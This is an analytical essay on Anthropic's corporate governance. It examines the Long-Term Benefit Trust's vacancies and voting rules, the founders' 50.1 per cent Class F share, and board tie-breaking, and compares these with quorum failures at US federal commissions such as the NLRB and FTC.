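Anthropic separated the role of overseeing the company from that of sitting on its board. At OpenAI, by contrast, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors, and its trustees may not own any of the company. The trust itself has five seats, so vacancies can weaken it just as they weaken a board.

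### A shareholder with no financial stake

An ordinary trust holds property for beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee who neglects their interests. Delaware also allows a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim instead. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, acting as Anthropic's outside lawyers, used this form when they designed the company's trust, as they describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust has the same purpose as the company, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Because it has no beneficiaries to enforce it, the trust agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but not to anyone who represents the public.

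Five voting trustees make the trust's decisions. A separate administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with narrow duties, keeps the arrangement under Delaware law.

The trust's power over the company comes from Class T stock, which only the trust holds. Anthropic created it in 2023 to replace a planned committee that had appeared in its investment documents since 2021. Class T stock lets the trust elect and remove some of the company's directors, at first one of five and now four of seven. It has no vote on general shareholder business and no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that began the company's public sale of shares. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found that the September 2026 charter also requires the trust to receive advance notice of certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently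 capable model or of a majority of the company's shares.

When Anthropic introduced the trustees in September 2023, it explained why they have no financial stake in the company. Shareholders elect directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. This encourages directors to put shareholders' returns first, while members of the public whom an AI system might harm have no similar power over directors. A trustee who owns no shares doesn't lose money if the directors delay a profitable model.

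The trustees depend on the company for information. Under an agreement with Anthropic, they may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit.

### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) summarises the rules in the final prospectus for the November 2026 share sale. The trust has five authorised places. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they may renew without limit.

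As Morley and colleagues describe the original rules, the trustees must also consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. This lets the company argue against a candidate but not veto one. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that receives the notices, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. When Richard Fontaine became a trustee, Anthropic published a statement in which he mentioned his conversations with her and with Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

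Morley and his co-authors present the one-year terms as a form of accountability, because trustees have to satisfy their colleagues every year. But if renewal takes the same majority as appointment, a majority faction could use the rule to drop a dissenting trustee within a year without giving a reason. Short terms also create more chances for a seat to become vacant, unless the trust agreement has a holdover rule.

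### Three years below full strength

| Date | Change | Sitting trustees | Vacancies | Votes needed to appoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic introduces Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 | 1 | 3 |
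| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The last column assumes that a majority means a majority of sitting trustees, the natural reading of a rule that lets "existing" trustees decide. Based on the announced changes, the trust has not had five trustees since December 2023, and for more than half of that time it had only three.

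Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, left the trust to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Christiano left to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic said that the trustees would elect replacements "in due course". The first replacement, Fontaine, joined about eighteen months after Matheny left. He heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute.

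In January 2026, Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust, and Bahl and Robinson finished their terms (Anthropic, 2026). That left Shah, who heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, as the only original trustee. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had also joined.

Cuéllar left after seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, a move the trust's rules did not prevent. The ban on owning shares is meant to keep trustees from having any interest in pleasing the company, but a trustee who hopes to work there has one anyway. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee.

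Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, filled one of the trust's two vacant seats on 21 October 2026. That seat had been open since at least January. Cuéllar left the other in August, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. It is the vacant seat in the November prospectus, leaving Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs as the sitting trustees.

People outside the company have found it hard to keep track of these changes. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) started a long online discussion of the trust. A news article from the end of May 2024, quoted in that discussion, mentioned Christiano's resignation but not Matheny's, which had happened five months earlier. In 2026 another participant counted three trustees and wondered whether investors had voted to make the trust smaller. The prospectus shows that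 there were still five places, but outsiders had been unable to tell whether places had been removed or left unfilled.

### Two votes for a successor

When the trust has three trustees, two of them can choose a new one. Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs each joined when there were three trustees, so two votes could have been enough to appoint each of them, though the trustees may well have agreed unanimously. If the rule counted authorized places instead of sitting trustees, an appointment would take three votes however many places were empty, and all three trustees would have had to agree on each of these appointments.

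With only three trustees in place, two allies could outvote the third and fill both empty seats with people who share their views, giving their faction four of the five votes. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, so the original two could indirectly decide who controls the company's board. Under the notice rule, the company would know about the appointments in advance, but the rule would not prevent them.

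Four trustees can split two to two. Unless the trust agreement has a tie-breaking rule, a tie would stop them from electing a director or appointing a fifth trustee, who would prevent further ties.

Under a rule that counts sitting trustees, a sole remaining trustee could choose all the others. If every trustee left, nobody would have the power to appoint successors, and the administrative trustee's duties are too narrow to help. Courts generally appoint a new trustee rather than let a trust fail. Until a court did so, any vacancies among trust-elected directors would probably stay open.

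### Changing the trust without its consent

Morley and colleagues list three ways to make a major change to the trust or its rights. The trustees and the shareholders can agree on it. The trustees and the company's directors could agree on it, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the directors. Without that limit, the trustees and directors they had chosen could have rewritten the terms between them. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also make the change against the trustees' wishes, which Anthropic calls a "failsafe".

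Anthropic did not at first say how large the supermajority was. Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from Delaware in June 2024, and AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the figures. Shareholders could meet the requirement with either a set share of all votes or separate majorities in three groups of shares.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all votes | 75% | 85% |
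| *Or all three of:* | | |
| Voting common shares held by the founders | more than half | 75% |
| Series A shares, sold to the earliest large investors | more than half | at least half |
| Other voting preferred shares, sold to later investors | more than half | 75% |

The second period was to start one year after the trust gained its full power to elect directors. According to a clause quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the trust would gain that power eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or on 24 May 2027 if that came sooner. AI Lab Watch put the start of that full power in November 2024, so the higher thresholds would have applied from November 2025.

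Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 per cent made the trust considerably safer, because holders of just over 15 per cent of the votes could now block a change, down from just over 25 per cent. But the alternative of three separate majorities may have been easier to meet. It excluded common shares held by anyone except the founders, so most employees had no say. The requirement for the Series A shares also fell very slightly, since exactly half was now enough.

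Both methods left out Class T and all nonvoting shares. Brian Israel, a lawyer for Anthropic, told a journalist in 2024 that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and would not count towards a supermajority. This kept the company's two largest corporate investors from voting to end the trust, but it also meant that the remaining shareholders needed fewer votes to end it.

Amending the charter's provisions on the trust also required approval from 75 per cent of the directors, which is four on a board of five. This did not protect the trust while it elected only one director, because the other four could approve a change without that director. Once the trust elected two directors, at least one of them had to agree, and once it elected three, at least two had to agree. The trust would lose this protection if it left its board seats empty or chose directors who sided with management.

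The charter changed again before the company sold shares to the public. In the September 2026 version, loops found no clause that lets shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shares. From this, loops inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October. A separate "Voting Agreement", which might restrict the trust's choice of directors, was also unpublished.

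The registration statement followed later that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from it that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote through one special share. Anthropic also created Class E stock for employees other than the founders, which carries votes only on certain matters, presumably including overruling the trust. These share classes came with the public offering, which Anthropic completed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

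The earlier terms required either 85 per cent of all votes or the support of both founders and investors. Under the new terms, if Mowshowitz is right, founders and employees can overturn a cautious decision by the trust without the investors' support. Investors cannot overturn one by themselves, which removes one of the dangers that critics had feared.

Altman and OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. A similar alliance of founders and employees at Anthropic could use a vote instead. Class E stock has no economic value, but many employees who hold it presumably also own ordinary shares, whose price could fall if the trust's directors halted a release. The trust can therefore restrain either the founders or the employees if the other group supports it, but it is unlikely to prevail against both.

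The registration statement also covers the possibility that the Class T stock ceases to exist or passes to someone who does not share Anthropic's mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, KSL reported. According to the filing, such provisions are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

### The case for a failsafe

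Anthropic has called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others. Its designers wanted an arrangement that nobody could easily undo when the stakes were high, but they also expected to have made mistakes. They thought the trustees would agree to most corrections, and the failsafe was for cases where they refused. The supermajority it required rose over time because the designers expected experience to reduce the need for corrections and more powerful AI to make the trust more important. Morley and colleagues add that the failsafe protects shareholders against the trustees' own actions.

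The trust's vacancies strengthen this argument. Under the published rules, nobody outside the trust can replace trustees who act lawfully but badly, except through the failsafe, and at times two people have been enough to choose a new trustee. If trustees lose everyone's confidence, a formal override that requires a very large majority is less destructive than the threats OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

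The original argument for the override was that it would protect shareholders and help correct errors in the trust's design, but this does not mean that founders and employees should hold it. The trust's main task is to choose directors who will supervise the company's management, which is led by two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei. An override that depended on somebody outside the company would serve the same purpose with less risk of capture.

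### Whether the trust is powerless

Stein-Perlman's post is more careful than its title. It argues that the public information in May 2024 was consistent with shareholders being able to strip the trust of its powers whenever they disliked its decisions. The threat alone might keep trustees from making decisions that shareholders would dislike. Anthropic had kept the trust agreement private, and Stein-Perlman took this as a sign that its terms would look bad. The post asks Anthropic to publish the terms on which others can change the trust, but does not argue that the trust should be as powerful as possible.

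The inference from secrecy turned out to be too strong, at least for the charter. Stein-Perlman read it a month later, found no major problem, and considered this a small point in the trust's favour, although the thresholds seemed low until November 2025. Stein-Perlman had also worried about the right of the company and some shareholders to enforce the trust, but later heard from an independent source that this is normal under Delaware law and matters only if the trustees break the rules.

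Participants in the discussion also argued about who has power in practice. One doubted that Amazon and Google would have invested billions in a company that might halt its work for months or years, and concluded that they must have more influence than the trust. Others replied that investors often accept a small chance of losing everything, and that these two may have thought a long halt unlikely. The replies are convincing, because an investment is evidence only of what the investors expected. Zinner makes a related point about the companies that supply Anthropic with chips and computing capacity. Their contracts give them rights that their nonvoting shares do not, but this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

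As loops reads the charter, the trustees only receive notice of certain actions and would have to rely on the directors they elected to block those actions. Under the 2024 charter, the notice period for a sale of half the voting power was five calendar days, which is little time for part-time trustees to meet, decide and persuade or replace directors. Some accounts overstate the trust's power, including Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, which calls the trust opaque and says that it can stop company decisions.

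The Trust can choose and dismiss most of Anthropic's directors, so it is not powerless. Its power is real as long as the founders and employees do not unite against it, but outsiders cannot tell how much the trustees already hold back to avoid that.

### Trustees with AI safety backgrounds

Stein-Perlman described Matheny and Christiano as the trust's two AI safety experts and worried in 2024 that the trustees would not replace them with other safety experts. Later appointments have largely confirmed that worry. Fontaine works on foreign policy and defence, Cuéllar on law and government, and Bernanke on economics. Mowshowitz wrote in October 2026 that the trust looked like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. That month's registration statement still listed AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise.

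None of the new trustees has Christiano's record of research on keeping AI systems under human control, but they do know something about AI. Cuéllar helped lead California's working group on frontier models before leaving for Anthropic. Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. Stubbs advised Harvard's largest faculty on generative AI and helped it get access to models including Anthropic's Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

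One defence is that trustees choose directors and do not test models. A former central banker may be better than a machine learning researcher at judging whether a director will stand up to a chief executive. But by 2024 Anthropic had also committed to sending the trust its safety evaluation results and quarterly reports on whether it was following its safety policy. Trustees need some technical knowledge to notice what is missing from such reports or when directors have misread them. They can ask the company for resources, which might pay for outside advisers, but they would still have to know when to ask. The fifth seat is vacant, and three of the four current trustees could appoint an AI safety specialist to fill it.

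## Anthropic's board and the founders' share

The trust's power over Anthropic depends on the directors who fill its four seats on the company's board. Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data software company Confluent, resigned from one of those seats in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. By 7 October the trust had not replaced him.

### Three votes to three

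At that time, three groups elected Anthropic's seven directors. Holders of common shares elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of voting preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. Zinner reports that the trust had held the right to four seats since February. It elected Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April, in a post reproduced in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trust's four directors had therefore served together for less than seven weeks.

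With every seat filled, the trust's directors could outvote the others four to three. Kreps's departure left three on each side. The charter then in force gave the chief executive a second vote to break a tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. If the directors had voted according to who elected them, Dario Amodei's second vote would have defeated the trust's directors four to three.

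Anthropic's registration statement describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. That description stays true during a vacancy, but an empty seat has no vote. An absence can have the same effect. If one of the trust's four directors is ill or recuses themselves, the other six directors can split evenly.

The casting vote matters most when management needs the board's approval, because a tie already defeats a motion to stop something. On a motion to dismiss Amodei, the conflict rule would have removed his casting vote, but three votes out of six would still not have been a majority. Delaware's default rule requires a majority of the directors present, so the motion would have failed even if he had attended and abstained. If he had stayed away, three votes out of five would have passed it.

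Directors do not have to vote in blocs, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic's board ever tied. All its directors have the same legal duty to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its mission. Razavi owed her seat to investors, not to the Amodeis. At OpenAI, Sutskever worked for Altman but still cast the deciding vote against him. The count shows what the rules would allow in a serious dispute, which is when the trust's majority would matter most.

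A shortage of trustees probably does not explain the long vacancy. The trust had only three when Kreps resigned, but two votes would probably have been enough to choose a director. Unless the charter provided otherwise, Delaware law would also have let Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan fill the seat themselves. But according to Zinner, one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval, and whoever gives it could keep the seat empty by refusing.

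An earlier version of the charter restricted the trust's directors in another way. Some decisions, listed in a private agreement with investors, needed the approval of either the preferred shareholders' director or 61 per cent of the directors, which is five on a full board of seven. The trust's four directors could not have made those decisions alone. loops found no such rule in the September 2026 charter, although the private agreement may still give investors some powers.

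### After the share offering

It is unclear whether the trust has since filled Kreps's seat. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists no new director between 26 October and 10 November 2026. On 19 November, the day the shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. It has that power even if one of the four seats is vacant.

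It is also unclear whether Anthropic kept the casting vote in the new charter it adopted for the offering. If it did, the chief executive can still break a three-to-three tie. Otherwise, a tied motion fails, which hurts management only when it needs the board's approval.

The offering did change who elects the other three directors. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report on a draft of the filing, says that shareholders as a whole would elect the Amodeis and a third director, whom the company had not yet named. The founders now hold a majority of that vote, so all three directors depend on them for their seats. The three are therefore somewhat more likely to vote as a bloc than when investors chose Razavi. If the third seat was empty after the offering and the trust had still not replaced Kreps, the trust's directors would have outnumbered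 the Amodeis three to two.

Even a full board might not vote on a particular model release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that the board make such decisions. Popular AI points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If management can release a model without the board's approval, the trust's directors need a majority to stop it, and a single vacancy could leave them without one.

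The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members in late October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Both are the trust's directors, but a committee of two is fragile. It deadlocks if they disagree, and if one resigns, Delaware's default rule lets the other act alone.

### One share with 50.1 per cent of the vote

Anthropic's founders control the general vote through a single Class F share, held by a company called the Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally and has no claim on profits. Holders of Class A shares, the kind the public can buy, have the other 49.9 per cent. Issuing more Class A shares does not reduce the founders' percentage.

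The LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic has also called a co-founder, is not a member and has no say in how the share is voted.

A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the share, so four people can control general shareholder votes. The founders' combined economic stake is much smaller, at roughly a tenth of Anthropic. This estimate is based on Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, which puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares and another block of 847 million shares at about 5 per cent of the company.

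If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders vote 60 to 40 for a proposal, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40, and the result is the same as if the Class F share did not exist. The founders still have some influence because they can vote their own Class A shares.

Having the Class F share copy the Class A vote when the founders disagree prevents deadlock. Delaware law generally requires a merger to win a majority of all outstanding votes, including those not cast. If the Class F share abstained instead, a merger would fail even if every Class A holder supported it, because they hold only 49.9 per cent of the votes. However, the rule transfers the decision from the founders to the public shareholders.

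### When founders leave

According to Ya Libnan, a founder can lose membership of the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". Founders are unlikely to lose membership by giving shares away. They have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98 per cent and still have a say over the Class F vote.

The share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, each departure changes how many people can direct the share. The following table assumes that nobody replaces a departing founder.

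| Founders in the LLC | Votes needed to direct the Class F share | Can they split evenly? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 4 | Yes, 3–3 |
| 5 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 3 | Yes, 2–2 |
| 3 | 2 | No |
| 2 or fewer | The share ends after 90 days | |

Control therefore becomes more concentrated before it ends. With three founders left, two of them can direct 50.1 per cent of the vote. If the third is outvoted, their one strong response is to resign, which starts the 90 days. The other two would probably keep control of the share during that period and could elect directors if a shareholders' meeting fell within it.

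If the rule required four votes no matter how many founders remained, a group of three could not direct the share, and the share's votes would follow the Class A votes. That would stop control from narrowing to two people, but public shareholders would gain power sooner.

Dina reports that each founder may name a confidential, ranked list of successors. According to Reuters' account of the September draft, the share starts to expire when two or fewer founders "or their successors" remain. Lichtenberg, writing about the October filing, mentions only the seven founders. If successors count, the share could last indefinitely, as long as enough of them are willing to serve.

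A list of successors protects the founders from one another, because the remaining founders do not choose the successor of a founder who has already named one, assuming they cannot reject that person. But the lists are confidential, so shareholders cannot know who might one day direct the majority of their company's votes or judge whether those people are suited to it.

### Staggered terms after the founders

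When the Class F share ends, Class A holders will control the general vote and the three seats that go with it. KSL reported that the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. On a board of seven, that means two groups of two and one of three, with one group up for election each year. Large American companies, by contrast, have mostly moved towards electing every director annually this century.

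Staggering adds little protection while the trust keeps its Class T share. A hostile bidder who bought most of the Class A shares could win three seats at most, and the trust's four directors would still be a majority. Staggering matters much more if the trust's special voting rights also disappear. Shareholders could then elect all seven directors, but a bidder would need two annual elections to win a majority. That delay suits a company worried about dangerous people acquiring its technology, and research on company boards gives no strong reason to expect staggering to reduce the company's value.

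Staggered terms also make directors harder to dismiss. By default, Delaware law lets shareholders remove a director on a staggered board only for cause, so a director in one of the three general seats could stay for up to three years against the shareholders' wishes. The trust should still be able to replace its own directors at will if the charter preserves its power to remove them.

### Who gains from each departure

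| Who leaves | Who gains power |
|---|---|
| One of the trust's directors | The other three directors, and the chief executive if the casting vote survived |
| A director in one of the other three seats | The trust's directors, until that seat is filled |
| A founder with a successor | The successor |
| A founder without a successor, with at least three founders left | The remaining founders, or Class A holders if the founders split evenly |
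| Enough founders to end the Class F share | Class A holders, who gain the general vote, and the trust, which loses its strongest rival |

The casting vote belonged to the office of chief executive rather than to Dario Amodei personally, so if he left, his successor would inherit it, but only if he or she was also a director. A majority of the board normally chooses the chief executive, so the trust's directors could decide who received the casting vote if all four were in place and agreed.

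Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and the trust to run it once enough of them have left. He is right that the trust would gain power as founders left, but "run" is too strong because trustees have no management role. The trust would still elect four directors, but the founders could no longer join with employees to overrule it, and thousands of unconnected shareholders would be slower to organise against it than seven colleagues. Large investment funds could still coordinate, particularly in a takeover.

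This succession plan handles the loss of one or two founders well. The company can act without replacing them, and disagreement leads to a shareholder vote instead of a stalemate. The plan is weaker in its last stage, when two people might hold all of the founders' power and the trust is next in line. The trust has had at least one vacancy since December 2023, and it left a seat on the company's board empty for more than four months while the company prepared for one of the largest share offerings in history.

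### Insulation and concentrated control

Anthropic justifies the founders' share by saying that its holders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In the filing, Anthropic warns that it may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests. It cites its decisions to limit access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and not to develop image and video generators. A founder who cannot be outvoted can make such choices without fearing that investors will elect someone less cautious.

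However, the founders did not need the Class F share to make those choices. Anthropic's leaders had never held extra votes before the offering, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company was private then, and public investors may be less patient, so its record does not show whether the founders need protection now.

Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* objects to similar arrangements, arguing that AI is too important for a few "founder kings" to govern without accountability to investors or the public. Large investors have long asked companies with unequal votes to set a date for ending them, and any financial benefits of such votes tend to fade quickly, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Voting on Voting Rights* (2025). Anthropic's founders' share ends when the founders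 leave, not on a set date, but MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* found that most of the 33 companies it studied with several share classes had no such ending at all.

Giving public shareholders more votes would be a doubtful way to improve AI oversight, because many would want Anthropic to release profitable models sooner. But shareholders sometimes push for safety against a founder's wishes. Activist shareholders spent years pressing Meta, whose founder controls its votes, over harm to children. Meta resisted them, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, Reuters reported.

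The critics' stronger point is that the founders control too many of the checks on their own power. They elect three directors, lead the management that the board supervises, and can apparently overrule the trust with the employees' help. The trust's four directors are the main check on them, and Frazier described relying on the trustees as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic could reduce that risk without changing the Class F share by setting a deadline for filling the trust's board seats and suspending the chief executive's casting vote, if it still exists, while any of those seats is empty.

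## US commissions that lost their quorum

Anthropic's trust left a seat on the company's board empty for more than four months, but the remaining directors could still meet and vote. Two US federal commissions have spent much longer with so few members that they could decide almost nothing. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) rules on disputes between employers, workers and unions. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the law on campaign money. The president nominates the members of both and the Senate confirms them, so the remaining members cannot fill vacancies themselves, whereas Delaware law lets even a sole remaining director do so.

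### A group of three with two members

Until 1947 the NLRB had three seats and a quorum of two. Congress then raised these to five seats and a quorum of three. It also let the board delegate any of its powers to a group of at least three members, with a quorum of two.

The board used this provision in December 2007, when it had four members. Two held recess appointments, which a president makes without the Senate's consent while it is away, and both appointments were about to expire. According to the Supreme Court's ruling in *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010), the four members authorised the general counsel, the agency's chief prosecutor, to conduct lawsuits that normally needed the board's case-by-case approval. They also delegated all the board's powers to a group of three: Wilma Liebman, Peter Schaumber and Peter Kirsanow. The delegation took effect on 28 December, and Kirsanow's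 appointment expired on the 31st. Liebman and Schaumber then ran the board alone, as a two-member quorum of the three-member group. Justice Department lawyers had advised in 2003 that this would be lawful.

Liebman and Schaumber decided almost 600 cases in 27 months. Liebman was a Democrat and Schaumber a Republican, according to Fisher Phillips' *Supreme Court Rules That Two-Member NLRB Did Not Have Authority To Act*. Each needed the other's vote, so neither party could use the arrangement against the other. But the delegation did not guarantee that the last two members would come from different parties. If both had belonged to the same party, that party would have controlled the agency.

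New Process Steel, a company that lost two of these cases, challenged the board's authority, and in June 2010 the Supreme Court ruled for the company by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that a group must keep three members for the delegation to remain valid. He reasoned that, on the government's reading, the board could put a third member in the group for one minute before her term expired and the other two could then act indefinitely, so the board's own quorum of three would mean very little. He added that Congress could have kept the old quorum of two if it had wanted two members to run the agency, and that the board's practice had been to form a new group whenever a member's term ended.

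The government pointed out that the statute set the group's quorum at two. Stevens replied that having a quorum does not prove that the group itself is validly constituted. Two members may act for a group of three if the third has to sit out a case, but not if there is no third member. The Delaware court in *Farley* later reasoned similarly about written consent, and in both cases judges refused to let a depleted board use a procedural rule to avoid its quorum requirement.

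According to Crowell & Moring's *New Process Steel* (2010), the ruling invalidated almost 600 decisions. The delegation had let the board keep issuing orders, but the ruling gave anyone still contesting an order grounds to overturn it. FERC's commissioners took less of a risk in 2017, when they gave staff the limited task of suspending certain rate filings. The ruling concerned powers delegated to a group of board members, so it left open how far an agency's staff may use delegated powers after the agency loses its quorum.

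The board's quorum came before the Supreme Court again in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014). President Obama had made three recess appointments to the board in January 2012, during a three-day break between brief formal sessions of the Senate. All nine justices agreed that the appointments were invalid. Five said the break was too short for the president to bypass the Senate, while the other four would have restricted recess appointments much further. Without the three appointees, the board had only two valid members, too few for a quorum, so its ruling against Noel Canning, a soft drink bottler, was void. The same objection could be raised against the other decisions the board made after those appointments, until the Senate confirmed a full board in the summer of 2013.

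A board can therefore learn long after a decision that it lacked a quorum, even if enough people attended. In the Stream case, the Delaware judge thought that improperly appointed directors could still bind their company to outsiders. Noel Canning shows that a regulator cannot count on similar protection when the losing party challenges its decision.

### The labour board in 2025

The NLRB had three members when President Trump took office in January 2025, the minimum for a quorum. That month Trump dismissed one of them, Gwynne Wilcox, although the statute allowed dismissal only for cause. This left Marvin Kaplan, a Republican, and David Prouty, a Democrat. A district court ordered the government to reinstate Wilcox, but the Supreme Court suspended the order while the case continued. NLRB members cannot stay on after their terms end, so Prouty was the only member left when Kaplan's term expired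 in August (Taft, *Agency Update*, 2025).

The Senate confirmed two Republicans, James Murphy and Scott Mayer, to the National Labor Relations Board on 18 December 2025. By then the board had gone almost 11 months without a quorum, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *A Christmas Miracle*. Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Faces Hefty Case Backlog as New Members Formally Join Board* (2026) reported that the new members did not take their oaths until 7 January, which left the board without a quorum for nearly three more weeks.

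Much of the agency kept working without a quorum. Mondaq's *NLRB Regains Its Quorum* reports that regional offices investigated complaints, ran union elections and argued cases before administrative law judges, who hear disputes first. Staff also continued to draft decisions for a future board to consider. But nobody could rule on appeals from the judges' decisions. NT Lakis' *Quorum to Be Restored at National Labor Relations Board* put the backlog at more than 500 cases.

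This delay helped whichever side had lost before a judge. An employer ordered to rehire a dismissed worker, for example, could put off doing so by appealing, because the board could not hear the appeal. But the lack of a quorum also helped unions in one respect, because the board could not overturn the precedents it had set in their favour under President Biden.

Those precedents had some protection even after the quorum returned. Morgan Lewis' *The Board Is Back* (2025) noted that the board lacked the three-member majority needed to overturn them. The three-vote requirement is a custom rather than a statutory rule, and Taft wrote that the two Republicans could overrule the precedents immediately. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican, James Macy, and gave Prouty a second term. Wiessner's *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control* (2026)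 reported that Republicans then had enough votes to undo the decisions.

### What remains of a fixed term

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court decided whether a president may dismiss commissioners without cause. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and by statute the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

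On 29 June 2026 the court ruled 6–3 for Trump. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who is accountable to voters for its use and must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent Congress had relied on to create independent commissions. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Constitution has no clause on removing such officials, that the founders disagreed about their removal, and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice.

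The decision formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. In a separate ruling the same day, the court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

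At most of these commissions, a fixed term now does little more than limit how long a member may stay. Staggered terms also lose most of their value, since a president who can dismiss members at any time need not wait for their terms to end. The same would probably be true of the AI regulators proposed in several bills before Congress, if those regulators could issue binding rules or penalise companies. *Slaughter* does not apply to private bodies such as Anthropic's trust, so their founding documents can still protect members from dismissal without cause.

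The dismissals of 2025 left the FTC under one-party control and the NLRB unable to decide cases, because their quorum rules differ. The FTC had two Republicans and two Democrats until Trump dismissed the Democrats. The FTC's own rules count a quorum from the commissioners in office, so the two Republicans could continue alone. Wilcox's dismissal also left the NLRB with two members, but its quorum is fixed at three.

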